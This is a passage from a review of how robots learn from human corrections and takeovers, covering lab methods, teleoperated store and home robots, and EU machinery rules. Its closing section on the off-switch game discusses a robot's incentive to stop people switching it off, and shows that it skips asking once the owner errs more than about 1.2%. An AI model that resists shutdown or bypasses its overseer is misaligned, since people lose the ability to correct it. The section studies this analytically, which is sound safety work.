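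Designers can avoid this by estimating β separately for each person, and can allow for limited attention by using a separate β for each feature. But no value of β can correct a robot's mistake about what the person meant. If someone rewards the bowl because they want the robot to pick it up, the robot has to recognise the reward as a suggestion, however reliable the person is.

The weakest assumptions are that a person's standards stay fixed and that their silence always means the same thing. People seem to judge a robot by what they have come to expect of it, so their feedback changes as the robot learns, even if what they want stays the same. COACH accounts for this when people give feedback by pressing buttons. For corrections and takeovers, a designer could give less weight to older silences, or occasionally show the person one of the robot's early attempts again and ask whether it is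 still good enough.

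## Training runs on physical robots

A clumsy takeover matters more on a physical robot than in a simulation, because every attempt takes real time and someone has to put the parts back before the next one. Training runs on hardware show whether human feedback is worth the effort, judged by how often the robot succeeds, how long it trains and how much work people do. In most recent runs, the robot learns from takeovers by reinforcement learning instead of just copying them, so it can become faster and more reliable than the person teaching it.

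### Demonstrate, practise, take over

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the recipe that many later systems extend or use for comparison. Their system, HIL-SERL, trains a robot arm as follows:

1. An operator steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one, which takes around five minutes. A neural network learns from these to recognise success from camera images, usually with over 95% accuracy. It gives the robot a reward of 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise.
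2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises by trial and error and updates its policy as it goes.
4. If the robot gets stuck or is about to fail, the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in three dimensions, and then hands control back.
5. The software keeps demonstrations and takeovers in one collection, and all practice, including takeovers, in another. Every training step draws half its examples from each, so the operator's actions keep their influence even when takeovers become rare.

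*ReF-HIL* (2026) follows much the same pattern, with 20 demonstrations for each of five tasks.

HG-DAgger also collects takeovers, but its robot copies them. HIL-SERL's robot uses them to learn a score for each action:

score of an action = reward now + d × score of the robot's next action

The discount d is slightly below 1. With d = 0.99, success 50 steps away is worth 0.61 and success 100 steps away is worth 0.37. The robot therefore chooses the quicker way even if the operator always took the slower one.

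Luo and colleagues found that robots improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let them explore. They warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, especially early in training. These takeovers lead the robot to overestimate its scores, because success follows from situations it can't yet handle alone.

### What HIL-SERL achieved

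HIL-SERL learned twelve skills, including plugging in computer parts, assembling shelves and flipping an object in a pan. It succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours per skill, except for fitting a timing belt, which took 6. These are some of the results:

| Skill | Training time | Success with HG-DAgger | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
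| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

For ten of the skills, Luo and colleagues gave HG-DAgger the same number of practice attempts and a similar number of takeovers. It succeeded 54% of the time on average, so the gap between it and HIL-SERL comes mainly from how the robot used the human input. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 9.6 for the robots that imitated people. By the end of training, its operators no longer had to take over.

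Luo and colleagues then removed parts of the human input. Without demonstrations or takeovers, the robot never succeeded at any of the three skills they tested. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, it inserted the memory card 48% of the time, never fitted the dashboard panel, and flipped the object every time. With takeovers and far fewer demonstrations, it succeeded every time at all three. Takeovers seem to matter most when the robot is unlikely to succeed by practising alone, because it learns nothing from a reward given only at the end until it first succeeds.

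A perfect score in 100 attempts is strong evidence of reliability, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Luo and colleagues varied the starting positions only within limits and did not test the robots in unstructured surroundings such as a home. Each skill also had to be trained from scratch.

### Two mobile robots in 15 minutes

HIL-SERL needs a network that recognises success. That is hard to provide for a task with no clear end, such as following someone down a corridor. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, use the takeovers themselves instead of a reward. Their method, PVP4Real, trains the robot's scores towards these targets:

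- the person's action during a takeover: +1
- the action the robot wanted to take at that moment: −1
- any action that the robot or person actually carried out: d × the best score available at the next step

The last rule passes scores back to earlier moments and lets the robot learn from uneventful stretches without assuming that everything it did there was worth copying. The robot also learns to imitate the person's actions directly.

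Peng and colleagues trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot on two tasks. In one, the robot had to move forward without hitting anything, and stop if a person jumped in front of it. In the other, it had to follow a person at a set distance. Training started from scratch and finished within 15 minutes. The robots made one decision every 0.2 seconds, so training took at most 4,500 decisions.

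This speed isn't directly comparable with HIL-SERL's, because a mobile robot mostly has to choose how fast to drive and turn, while an arm fitting a memory card has to control its position, angle and force. PVP4Real's rule for passing scores back may reward mistakes that lead to takeovers. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two estimates of value.

### π\*0.6 and practice at scale

HIL-SERL and PVP4Real train small policies for single tasks. The robotics company Physical Intelligence applied a similar method to a vision-language-action model with billions of parameters, which it had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Its paper *π*0.6* (2025) compares the process to learning to build boxes, where someone shows you the basics, coaches you through your mistakes and then leaves you to practise.

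Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, call the training method RECAP. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. From these labels, a separate network learns to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done. RECAP then judges a stretch of movement by how much time it saved:

advantage = steps expected before − steps taken − steps expected afterwards

Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the network predicts that it needs 200 more steps. After 50 steps, the network predicts 120 more. The advantage is 200 − 50 − 120 = 30, so the movement saved time. If the network instead predicted 170 more steps, the advantage would be −20. RECAP labels each movement "positive" or "negative" by comparing its advantage with a threshold, and the model learns to produce movements that match either label. When the robot is working, the model receives the "positive" label, so it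 can learn from bad attempts without copying them.

RECAP always labels takeovers as positive. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always make good corrections, but they acknowledge that experts vary and that taking over disrupts the task. They use takeovers to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find, and leave refinements such as speed to the robot's own practice.

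The practice and takeovers more than doubled the robot's hourly output in making espresso and folding varied laundry. Failures on these tasks fell by about half. Success rates passed 90% on every task except the varied laundry. In longer demonstrations, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

Training took much more practice than in HIL-SERL. For assembling cardboard boxes, each of two rounds used 600 attempts without takeovers and 360 with them. If an attempt took five minutes, the 1,920 attempts would take 160 hours of robot time. People also had to judge the attempts and reset the scene. The robot completed fewer boxes per hour after the first round than before, but twice as many after the second. The published results show that takeovers can be part of a successful training programme for a large model. However, Amin and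 colleagues did not train the box robot without takeovers, so the results don't show how much it gained from them.

### Takeovers that are poor examples

RECAP's assumption that takeovers are good fails for robots that are hard to steer. In the Q-OIL study, experienced operators of a simulated arm often chose actions no better than the robot's own, and a humanoid with jointed hands is even harder to control. In *ROVE* (2026), from researchers at XPENG Robotics and three universities, a takeover of such a robot begins with a supervisor pausing it, and a second person wearing a virtual-reality headset then tries to match its pose. Even skilled operators then hesitate, pull the hands back or spend time adjusting before they make progress.

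The ROVE training method divides each attempt into the robot's own work, the operator's adjustment period and the recovery. It adds a large penalty at the end of the adjustment period, as though the attempt had failed there, so that the robot doesn't learn to value the mistake or the hesitation. The recovery keeps its good score if it leads to success.

ROVE also estimates value optimistically. Suppose half the attempts from a position take 100 more steps, and the other half go so badly that they count as 500. The average is 300, but a good operator or policy could expect about 100. ROVE uses *expectile regression*, which gives more weight to outcomes better than the current estimate. If these count nine times as much as worse ones, the estimate is 140 steps. A policy trained against this estimate has to match the better recoveries, because mediocre ones no longer count as an improvement.

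ROVE was tested on wiping marks off a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster. A robot that only imitated the takeovers, using HG-DAgger, did worse on both tasks than before and often moved hesitantly. Over three rounds with ROVE, success rose from 9 to 16 out of 20 attempts at the whiteboard and from 17 to 26 out of 30 at the toaster. With samples this small, 16 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 56% and 94%.

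The position of the penalty may matter too. When the researchers put it at the start of the takeover, success on the whiteboard task fell to 50%. But in that run they also judged movements over longer stretches, and that change alone had lowered success from 80% to 65%. Moving the penalty therefore accounts for only 15 percentage points, or three attempts out of 20.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat a takeover as a preference comparison between two actions. The person's action is the preferred one, and whatever the robot was about to do at that moment is the rejected one. The robot learns to move closer to the preferred action and further from the rejected one, in addition to learning from a reward for success. How strongly it follows the person depends on what it has learned since:

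strength = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of the robot's present choice − score of the person's action))

The strength is 0.73 if the person's action scores 1 higher than the robot's own choice, 0.5 if the two score the same, and 0.27 if the robot's choice now scores 1 higher. An old correction therefore loses influence once the robot has found a better action. A separate network learns to predict this strength from the robot's situation, and training keeps the prediction low where nobody has taken over.

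Mo and colleagues compared OHP-RL with several other methods on a physical arm. SiLRI, which also allows for imperfect takeovers, imitates them only partly.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

OHP-RL's advantage over SiLRI is clear only for the ball. But when operators moved the arm to safety instead of back towards the goal, SiLRI's success rate with the sandbag fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell only from 68% to 52%. This is good evidence for treating a rough correction as a comparison instead of an example to copy. The comparison couldn't replace the reward for success, though, and without that reward OHP-RL succeeded at pressing the bell only 34% of the time.

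### Tuning large models on preferences

Comparisons of this kind can also train a large pretrained model. In Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, the operator wears a headset that shows where the robot plans to move over the next 1.5 seconds. If the plan looks wrong, the operator takes over before the robot carries it out. During the takeover, the robot keeps proposing a new plan every half second. While the operator keeps steering, the software counts each plan as rejected and pairs it with what the arm did over the following 1.5 seconds. It counts the last plan before the operator lets go as accepted.

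The method, PHIL, uses the exponential choice formula for two options, with the model's copying error in place of reward:

P(correction preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (error on rejected plan − error on correction)))

Training makes this probability as high as possible for the recorded pairs, while the model continues to imitate its original demonstrations.

Jiang and colleagues tuned X-VLA, a pretrained vision-language-action model, on three household tasks, including folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer. Each task had 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations, followed by only five attempts with corrections. Average success was 32% with demonstrations alone, 58% with HG-DAgger and 77% with PHIL, based on 25 test attempts per condition.

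That comparison changed two things at once, since only PHIL's operator had the headset preview. Jiang and colleagues tested the changes separately on a smaller diffusion policy with four tasks. Averaging their results over the tasks gives the following success rates:

| Training method | Corrections without preview | Corrections with preview | Mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 37% | 40% | 52% |
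| PHIL | 31% | 54% | 12% |

PHIL performs well only when trained on corrections made with the preview. Its performance drops sharply with the mixture, possibly because some corrections back away from an object while others continue towards it, and the method turns both into firm preferences. HG-DAgger trained on the mixture comes within two points of PHIL's best result. With either method, robots trained on corrections made with the preview also performed fewer unnecessary recoveries, such as backing away when nothing had gone wrong.

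In related work on large models, *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) cites a method called HAPO, which uses takeovers to steer such models away from unwanted motions.

### Who decides when to step in

In HIL-SERL, OHP-RL and PHIL, the operator decides when to take over. PHIL's preview makes this decision easier, but the operator still has to watch every attempt. A 90-minute training run therefore requires at least 90 minutes of someone's attention, even if they rarely take over.

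ThriftyDAgger leaves the decision to the robot, based on novelty and risk. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, argue that such criteria miss the commonest reason for takeovers during training, which is that the robot is safe but getting nowhere. Their system estimates how close the robot is to success, on a scale from 0 to 1, and checks whether this value is still rising:

risk = (1 − current value) × sum over recent steps of (expected progress − actual progress)

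Suppose the robot should gain 0.05 per step but has been stuck at 0.4 for five steps. If all five steps count equally, the risk is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. A robot that gains 0.05 per step has zero risk. The sum keeps the system from reacting to a brief dip, such as when a gripper lets go to get a better hold. But a robot stuck at 0.9 has a risk of only 0.025, so the system may be slow to help a robot that jams just before the end.

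When the risk is high, UniIntervene searches its memory of earlier takeovers for a similar situation and steers the robot to a promising position reached after that takeover. The operator handles the remaining problems. On five tasks, people controlled the robot for 14.6% of steps, compared with 34.3% with HIL-SERL, a reduction of 57%. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, but with 20 test attempts per task, that difference could easily be due to chance.

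Before the robot's training begins, UniIntervene learns when to intervene, so it can keep helping a robot that no longer needs it. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) learns this during training. It repeatedly chooses between letting the robot act alone, guiding it back to the path of a demonstration and running a programmed routine for the task. The system receives a small penalty each time it guides the robot or runs the routine, and it regularly makes the robot work without help to measure how much the robot has improved.

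People controlled the robot for only 0.77% of steps with this system, compared with 54% with HIL-SERL, and the success rate was 90%, compared with 84%. This is the strongest evidence that software can take over most of the rescuing. But the 0.77% doesn't include the work of giving the demonstrations and preparing the routines, and a person still has to supervise the robot and be ready to stop it in an emergency.

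The share of steps under human control also depends on who supervises and how. HIL-SERL succeeded 85% of the time at wiping a whiteboard in both studies, but people controlled it for 30.5% of steps in the first and 63.1% in the second. A reduction of 57% or more may not carry over to another operator.

### The same method in other laboratories

HIL-SERL's perfect record comes from the group that built it. Researchers who have used it as a comparison for their own methods report lower success rates:

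| Study | Tasks | HIL-SERL | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 12 | 100% | – |
| Mo and colleagues | 3 | 50% | 79% |
| Deng and colleagues | 5 | 81% | 88% |
| Lin and colleagues | 5 | 84% | 90% |

Most of the tasks were different, and some were probably harder. But Deng and colleagues also had HIL-SERL insert memory cards, and it succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts instead of 100 of 100. Their set-up, training or operator may have suited HIL-SERL less well. People also tend to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's, so the improvement each study reports over an older method, including HIL-SERL's lead over HG-DAgger, is more likely to be too large than too small.

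Nearly all these systems learned from people who were good at controlling robots. Amin and colleagues used expert operators, and Lin and colleagues write that current systems require a skilled operator to monitor training continuously. These results don't show what a robot would learn from its owner, who may take over late or not know how to use a SpaceMouse. ROVE and OHP-RL are the most relevant here because they were designed for poor corrections, but their operators were not beginners at home either.

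### Improving without human correction

The same studies provide some of the best evidence that robots can learn without corrections. Luo and colleagues' robot learned in 75 minutes to whip a block out of a Jenga tower without knocking the tower over, and reached a 100% success rate. Its training included 30 demonstrations but no corrections, because a person couldn't usefully take control in the middle of a whip stroke. A policy trained only to imitate 50 demonstrations succeeded 8% of the time.

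Amin and colleagues also left out takeovers when they trained their robot to fold T-shirts and shorts. After two rounds of 300 attempts, the robot folded 50% more items per hour. Its success rate was above 90% after the first round. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often led it to fold the collar face down. After two rounds of 600 attempts without takeovers, it succeeded 97% of the time.

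In all these cases, the robot started from demonstrations, and someone or something had to judge whether each attempt succeeded. The folding robot could already do much of the task, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. The dashboard robot started with no such ability, and its success rate was still zero after training with 200 demonstrations and no takeovers. Whether corrections are worth the effort therefore depends largely on how often the robot succeeds before anyone corrects it. As pretrained models get better at new tasks, fewer robots should need corrections just to get started.

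AutoSERL replaces the operator's corrections with automatic guidance based on a single demonstration. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it reduced the share of steps under human control to 14%, but it succeeded 74% of the time, ten percentage points less than HIL-SERL. Automatic guidance can thus save work but produce a worse policy, although UniIntervene++ avoided this trade-off on the same tasks.

Other researchers are trying to remove the need for demonstrations. Robohub's *Teaching robot policies without new demonstrations* (2025) presents ReWiND, which learns a reward function that responds to written instructions. The robot uses this function to practise a new task from a written instruction, so nobody has to demonstrate it. IoT Tech News (2026) reports that GEN-1.5, a model from Generalist AI, can pick up a new task from one demonstration lasting a few seconds, with no further training.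 Its success rates are modest and the tasks are short and simple, so it cannot yet replace the hours of practice that produced near-perfect results. But it could provide the first few successes a robot needs before it can improve through practice.

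## Observations of robots taught in everyday use

Most information about how people teach robots outside the laboratory comes from robot makers, their suppliers and journalists. They often report how many people teach the robots, but seldom how the teaching changed the robots' behaviour. A study in two English primary schools provides more detail, because researchers recorded the robot's suggestions and how the person teaching it responded to them.

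### A robot tutor that asks first

Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues tested the SPARC method (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies) in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (2019). The robot suggests actions, and a person decides whether it carries them out. In Plymouth, 75 children aged 8 to 10 played a touchscreen game about what animals eat, with a small humanoid robot as their tutor. The children fed animals by moving them to plants or other animals, and had to keep them alive as long as possible. The robot could encourage a child, repeat the rules, point something out or move an animal towards its food. It had 655 possible actions, counting each combination of animals and objects separately.

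The researchers divided the children into three groups of 25. The first group had a passive robot that gave only the initial instructions. The second had a robot that learned from a human teacher during the games. The third had a robot that acted without supervision, using what it had learned with the second group.

The teacher was a doctoral student in psychology who didn't know how the software learned or what the researchers expected to find. (She later became one of the paper's authors.) She sat out of the children's sight with a tablet. The robot started with no policy at all and learned from her responses:

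- If she chose an action herself, the robot carried it out and stored it as an example.
- If she accepted a suggestion, the robot carried it out and stored it with a positive reward.
- If she cancelled a suggestion, the robot didn't carry it out and stored it with a negative reward.
- If she did nothing, the robot assumed that the suggestion was acceptable and carried it out after a short delay.

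If she replaced a suggestion with another action, the robot learned only from the action she chose and did not count the suggestion as bad.

The software described each moment of the game with 210 numbers, such as each animal's energy and the time since the child last touched something. When the teacher chose an action, she also marked which parts of the game had mattered. For example, she might have the robot move the mouse towards the wheat and mark the mouse's energy and its distance from the wheat. The robot would then suggest this move whenever those two numbers were similar, whatever the other 208 were. This let it learn from few examples.

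### What the children and the teacher did

After just over three hours of teaching, the robot could run without supervision. It used the same types of action as the teacher, with similar timing after a child fed an animal, but with different frequencies for most of them.

Children with either active robot discovered more of the correct pairs of animals and food than children with the passive robot, but all three groups did about equally well in the knowledge tests. On average, children gained between 11% and 14% of the marks they had missed at the start. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the learned behaviour only with a passive robot. A robot that gave random prompts might have helped the children just as much.

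The teacher's workload didn't fall over the 25 sessions, although the researchers had expected it to. The numbers of suggestions she accepted, suggestions she refused and actions she started herself all stayed roughly constant. In one minute with the 23rd child, the robot made eight suggestions. She accepted two, replaced two with other actions and told the robot to wait four times.

The teacher felt that the work had become easier, and she began typing notes on a laptop while supervising. Counting button presses may therefore miss part of what makes teaching tiring. Practice with the controls could have made each decision easier without reducing the number of decisions.

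Her diary helps explain why she kept refusing. The robot made suggestions so often that she couldn't always consider them, and in the third session she was cancelling everything to keep the robot from acting inappropriately. Ten sessions later, she noted that many suggestions were good but that she was "auto-skipping them". Each good suggestion she cancelled became an example of what not to do. An overloaded teacher can therefore give a robot false criticism, just as an inattentive one can give it false approval. Waiting longer between suggestions might have brought the robot more accurate feedback, but the study didn't test this. It also involved only one teacher, and each child took part in only one session.

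### Sirius

SPARC's teacher approved actions before the robot carried them out. In most commercial systems, the robot acts first and a person takes over when something goes wrong. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) designed a system called Sirius to turn this supervision into training data while the robot does useful work. The person makes sure the task gets done, and between rounds the robot learns from the recordings.

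Sirius uses behaviour cloning but gives some recorded steps more weight than others. It sorts them into demonstrations, the robot's own work, takeovers, and the last 15 robot actions before each takeover. Those 15 actions correspond to about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time. The weight of each step is

weight = share the group should have in training ÷ share it has in the recordings

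The recorded steps should be weighted so that takeovers make up half of the training data and the steps just before takeovers are left out. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other work makes up the rest. Suppose 10% of the recorded steps are demonstrations, 10% are takeovers, 5% come just before takeovers and 75% are the robot's other work. Each takeover step has a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, each demonstration step a weight of 1, and each step of the robot's other work a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.53.

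Sirius treats the absence of operator intervention as weak approval. It discards the steps just before a takeover, whereas Expert Intervention Learning uses them as bad examples.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two physical ones, fitting gears onto shafts and packing coffee pods. After three rounds, its policies outperformed the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the physical arm. People also had to take over less with each round. When the system kept only 500 attempts in memory, it did best if it discarded those with the fewest takeovers. It then learned faster than with all the data, and at least as well.

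The physical tasks were laboratory versions of factory work, and each had only one operator, who had to watch constantly. Sirius also relies on the operator steering well. Operators in Teegavarapu and colleagues' simulated tasks often steered poorly, and a system that gives takeovers half the weight in training would copy many of their poor actions.

### Systems that built on Sirius

One person can't watch a whole fleet of robots continuously, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, developed Sirius-Fleet, which calls a person only when it predicts trouble. A neural network predicts what the robot's cameras will see next. The system then checks whether the predicted scenes resemble the moments before earlier takeovers or are unlike anything in its data. If either check raises an alarm, a person starts watching and decides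 whether to take over.

The first round still needed constant supervision, because the system had no takeovers to learn from. Over three rounds, the robots' success rate without help rose by 13% in simulation and by 45% on a physical arm. With help, it exceeded 95% in both settings. The study involved five operators and one type of arm. The researchers consider the system best suited to slow tasks in which a person can easily correct mistakes.

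*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes training with human takeovers across many robots that share a policy for each task. In its version of HG-DAgger, the policy copies only stretches in which a person supplied every action. This leaves out the hesitation and abrupt movements that often occur when control switches between person and robot.

Owners might also notice a delay before their corrections take effect. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) points out that systems such as Sirius retrain the policy offline, so it doesn't improve until the next round of training ends. Other methods keep the main policy fixed and learn a separate adjustment from people's corrections.

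### People paid to demonstrate

Many companies collect most of their demonstrations before a robot reaches a customer. At Encord in San Francisco, an employee may spend eight hours a day steering robot arms to pour coffee, then emptying the mug back into the pot by hand. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) reports that Encord charges clients up to $1,000 per hour of data. The article also describes a site in Massachusetts with 100 robots, whose operators work from Boston, Mexico and the Philippines, and more than 40 state-owned data-collection sites in China.

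This data is expensive because every hour of recording requires a robot and a person. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. Reviewers for the Japanese robot maker Telexistence rejected 91 of 183 demonstrations of picking up blocks. According to Owens (2026), in *Amazon just put AI into human-trained store robots. Is this the future?*, some operators had picked up a block of the wrong colour, and some recordings showed the robot standing idle for long periods. An automatic reviewer flagged 72 of the demonstrations, but it had trouble distinguishing blue blocks from purple ones.

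The Encord employee deletes attempts in which coffee spills. Such strict selection may have a drawback, because a policy trained only on clean attempts has few examples of how to recover from a mistake. Companies may have to collect those examples later through takeovers, when the robot is already working for customers.

Some of this work requires little training. Compton (2026) reports in *San Francisco startup offered $20 an hour to walk robot dogs* that the company sought people to operate four-legged robots on the city's streets at that rate, with no robotics experience required. Other companies record people without a robot. In *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs*, Hadid and Khandekar (2026) describe factory workers in India whose employers ask them to wear cameras. The workers are doing their usual jobs, so their movements are closer to implicit feedback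 than to a demonstration, even though they know they are being recorded.

### The operators behind store robots

Telexistence has deployed more than 300 robots to restock drinks at major Japanese convenience-store chains. If a robot drops a can, someone in Manila can put on a virtual-reality headset and use the robot's arm to pick it up. Astro Robotics monitors the robots from Manila around the clock, according to reporting by the news site Rest of World quoted in Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*.

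About 60 people do this work, for $250 to $315 a month, according to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, which summarises the same reporting. For a 160-hour month, that would be less than $2 an hour. The operators also help train the AI systems meant to replace them. The stores don't hire them directly. According to the South China Morning Post, FamilyMart, one of the chains, pays Telexistence a monthly fee that covers the robot, its maintenance and remote support.

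ABI Research's *Teleoperation Minimizes Risk for Physical AI Ventures* lists several companies besides Telexistence that use remote operators, including Ocado, Pickle Robot and Nomagic. Near Shenzhen, workers for the startup IO-AI Tech wear headsets and motion-tracking equipment to control humanoids meant for factories and convenience stores, according to *Operating a Humanoid With Your Body Is a Hot Job*.

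### Home robots with a person at the controls

Homes are harder than shops because every kitchen has a different layout. The best-known home robot that relies on operators is NEO, a humanoid from 1X. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, gives its price as $20,000, or $499 a month, and writes that operators will control it at first because it can't yet work fully on its own. In October 2026, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* still described NEO as controlled by an operator in a headset. ABI Research notes that 1X presents remote control as a temporary measure.

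The cleaning service Gatsby has had an operator in Mexico remotely control a humanoid robot to clean a home in the United States. Its co-founder told the Miami Herald that precise hand and arm movements were still very difficult. Remote control also lets strangers see inside people's homes.

Buyers can find it hard to tell how much of the work a robot does by itself. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from a small website, checked ten promotional videos from robot makers. Three were labelled as showing a robot acting on its own, and five had no information about whether it was. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason not to treat a smooth video as evidence of what a robot has learned.

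### Why takeover rates are hard to compare

Slashdot's summary gives a takeover rate of about 4% for the store robots. Telexistence earlier said that the robots work without human help 98% of the time, and NVIDIA, one of its suppliers, writes that they restock drinks automatically more than 98% of the time. It is more likely that people counted different things than that the robots got worse.

A 4% rate of operator help can mean very different amounts of work, depending on whether it is a share of drinks or of time. Telexistence estimates that a busy store restocks more than 1,000 drinks a day. If operators help with 4% of 1,000 drinks, they help 40 times a day. If each time takes five minutes, they control the robot for 200 minutes, or 14% of a 24-hour day. If the 4% refers to time, they control it for only 58 minutes a day.

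The rate also depends on who decides when a person steps in. *ARMADA* (2025), a system in which robots detect their own failures, reduced its takeover rate by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. However, ARMADA had more room to improve because a feature that rewinds the robot after a failure made its starting rate higher, so its larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that people end up doing less work.

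A falling takeover rate can also mean that supervision has become more relaxed. As people take over less often, Sirius-Fleet becomes less likely to call an operator in unfamiliar situations. This makes sense if the robot has improved. But if operators have only become less attentive, fewer calls will lower the takeover rate further. Someone who watches many robots at once may also miss mistakes that a dedicated supervisor would correct.

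Takeover rates are easier to interpret alongside the robot's success rate without help, because a robot that nobody helps can fail every time and still have a takeover rate of zero. Liu and colleagues report Sirius-Fleet's success with and without help, and a score that compares success with the amount of human intervention. Companies could also publish how many hours people spend watching the robots, because operators in Manila must be on duty even when every robot is working well.

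### Rules for machines that learn after sale

Safety rules have traditionally required machines to be assessed before sale, but a robot that learns from its users may behave differently a year later. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) addresses this problem. It was adopted in 2023 and, after a correction to the date, applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a directive from 2006.

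The regulation uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" for machines that change in this way. Before selling one, the manufacturer has to assess the hazards that could foreseeably arise as its behaviour evolves as intended. The manufacturer also sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. If a self-evolving machine can operate with varying levels of autonomy, its control system has to meet further requirements:

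- It must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.
- If software performs a safety function, the system must record data about safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

Manufacturers need an independent assessment if a self-evolving system based on machine learning performs a safety function. Suppose a kitchen robot learns which ingredients its owner wants, while a fixed program limits its speed near people. The learned preferences wouldn't trigger this requirement because they don't perform a safety function. If the robot instead learned from its owner's pushes how fast it may safely move near people, that learning probably would.

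The regulation also covers changes that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan. Such a change counts as a "substantial modification" if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs significant new protective measures. A business that makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine. Learned changes that the manufacturer planned for don't count, so responsibility depends partly on what the manufacturer said the robot could learn. This could be hard to settle for a robot that accepts almost any spoken instruction.

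Technical standards set more detailed requirements. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025. The new edition adds cybersecurity requirements and incorporates those for robots that work close to people, which had previously been in a separate document. It doesn't cover household robots. Personal care robots have their own standard, ISO 13482, first published in 2014, long before companies began selling humanoids that learn from remote operators.

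## Evidence on safety: proofs, supervised training and known failures

Human teaching could make a robot safer in three ways. A robot that is unsure what people want may let them stop it. A supervisor can prevent accidents while the robot is learning. The robot may also learn safe habits that last after the supervisor leaves. Each of these needs separate evidence, because a car whose supervisor prevents every crash in training may still crash without one.

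### Will an uncertain robot let people switch it off?

A robot that earns reward for delivering coffee earns nothing while it is off, so it has a reason to keep people from using its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a robot would have a reason to leave the switch alone. Their robot is designed to do what is best for its owner but is uncertain how much the owner would value a planned action. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the owner to either allow it or switch the robot off.

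Suppose a robot is tidying a desk and considers throwing out a pile of papers. As far as it knows, this could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to the owner, with all values equally likely, and being off is worth 0. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through the same figures for an assistant that books hotels:

- If the robot acts without asking, the average result is 10.
- If it switches itself off, the result is 0.
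- If it waits, the owner approves 60% of the time, and the action is then worth 30 on average. The result is 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Waiting is best because the owner filters out the bad cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the owner always decides correctly, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad. This holds even for a confident robot. For example, if the papers are equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90, acting at once gives an average of 40 and waiting gives 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

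The proof requires the robot to treat the owner's decision as information about what the owner wants. If the robot regards being switched off as a random event, it gains nothing by waiting for that decision.

### When the owner makes mistakes

The confident robot gains only half a point by asking, and a small amount of human error wipes this out. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability ε, then

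value of waiting = 40.5 − 41ε

This is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%, and the robot then does better by not asking. For the less confident robot, waiting has a value of 18 − 26ε and remains the best choice until the owner is wrong 31% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version of this trade-off. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

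advantage of waiting = σ² × (how strongly the owner's decision depends on the value) − |μ| × (probability that the owner overrules the robot)

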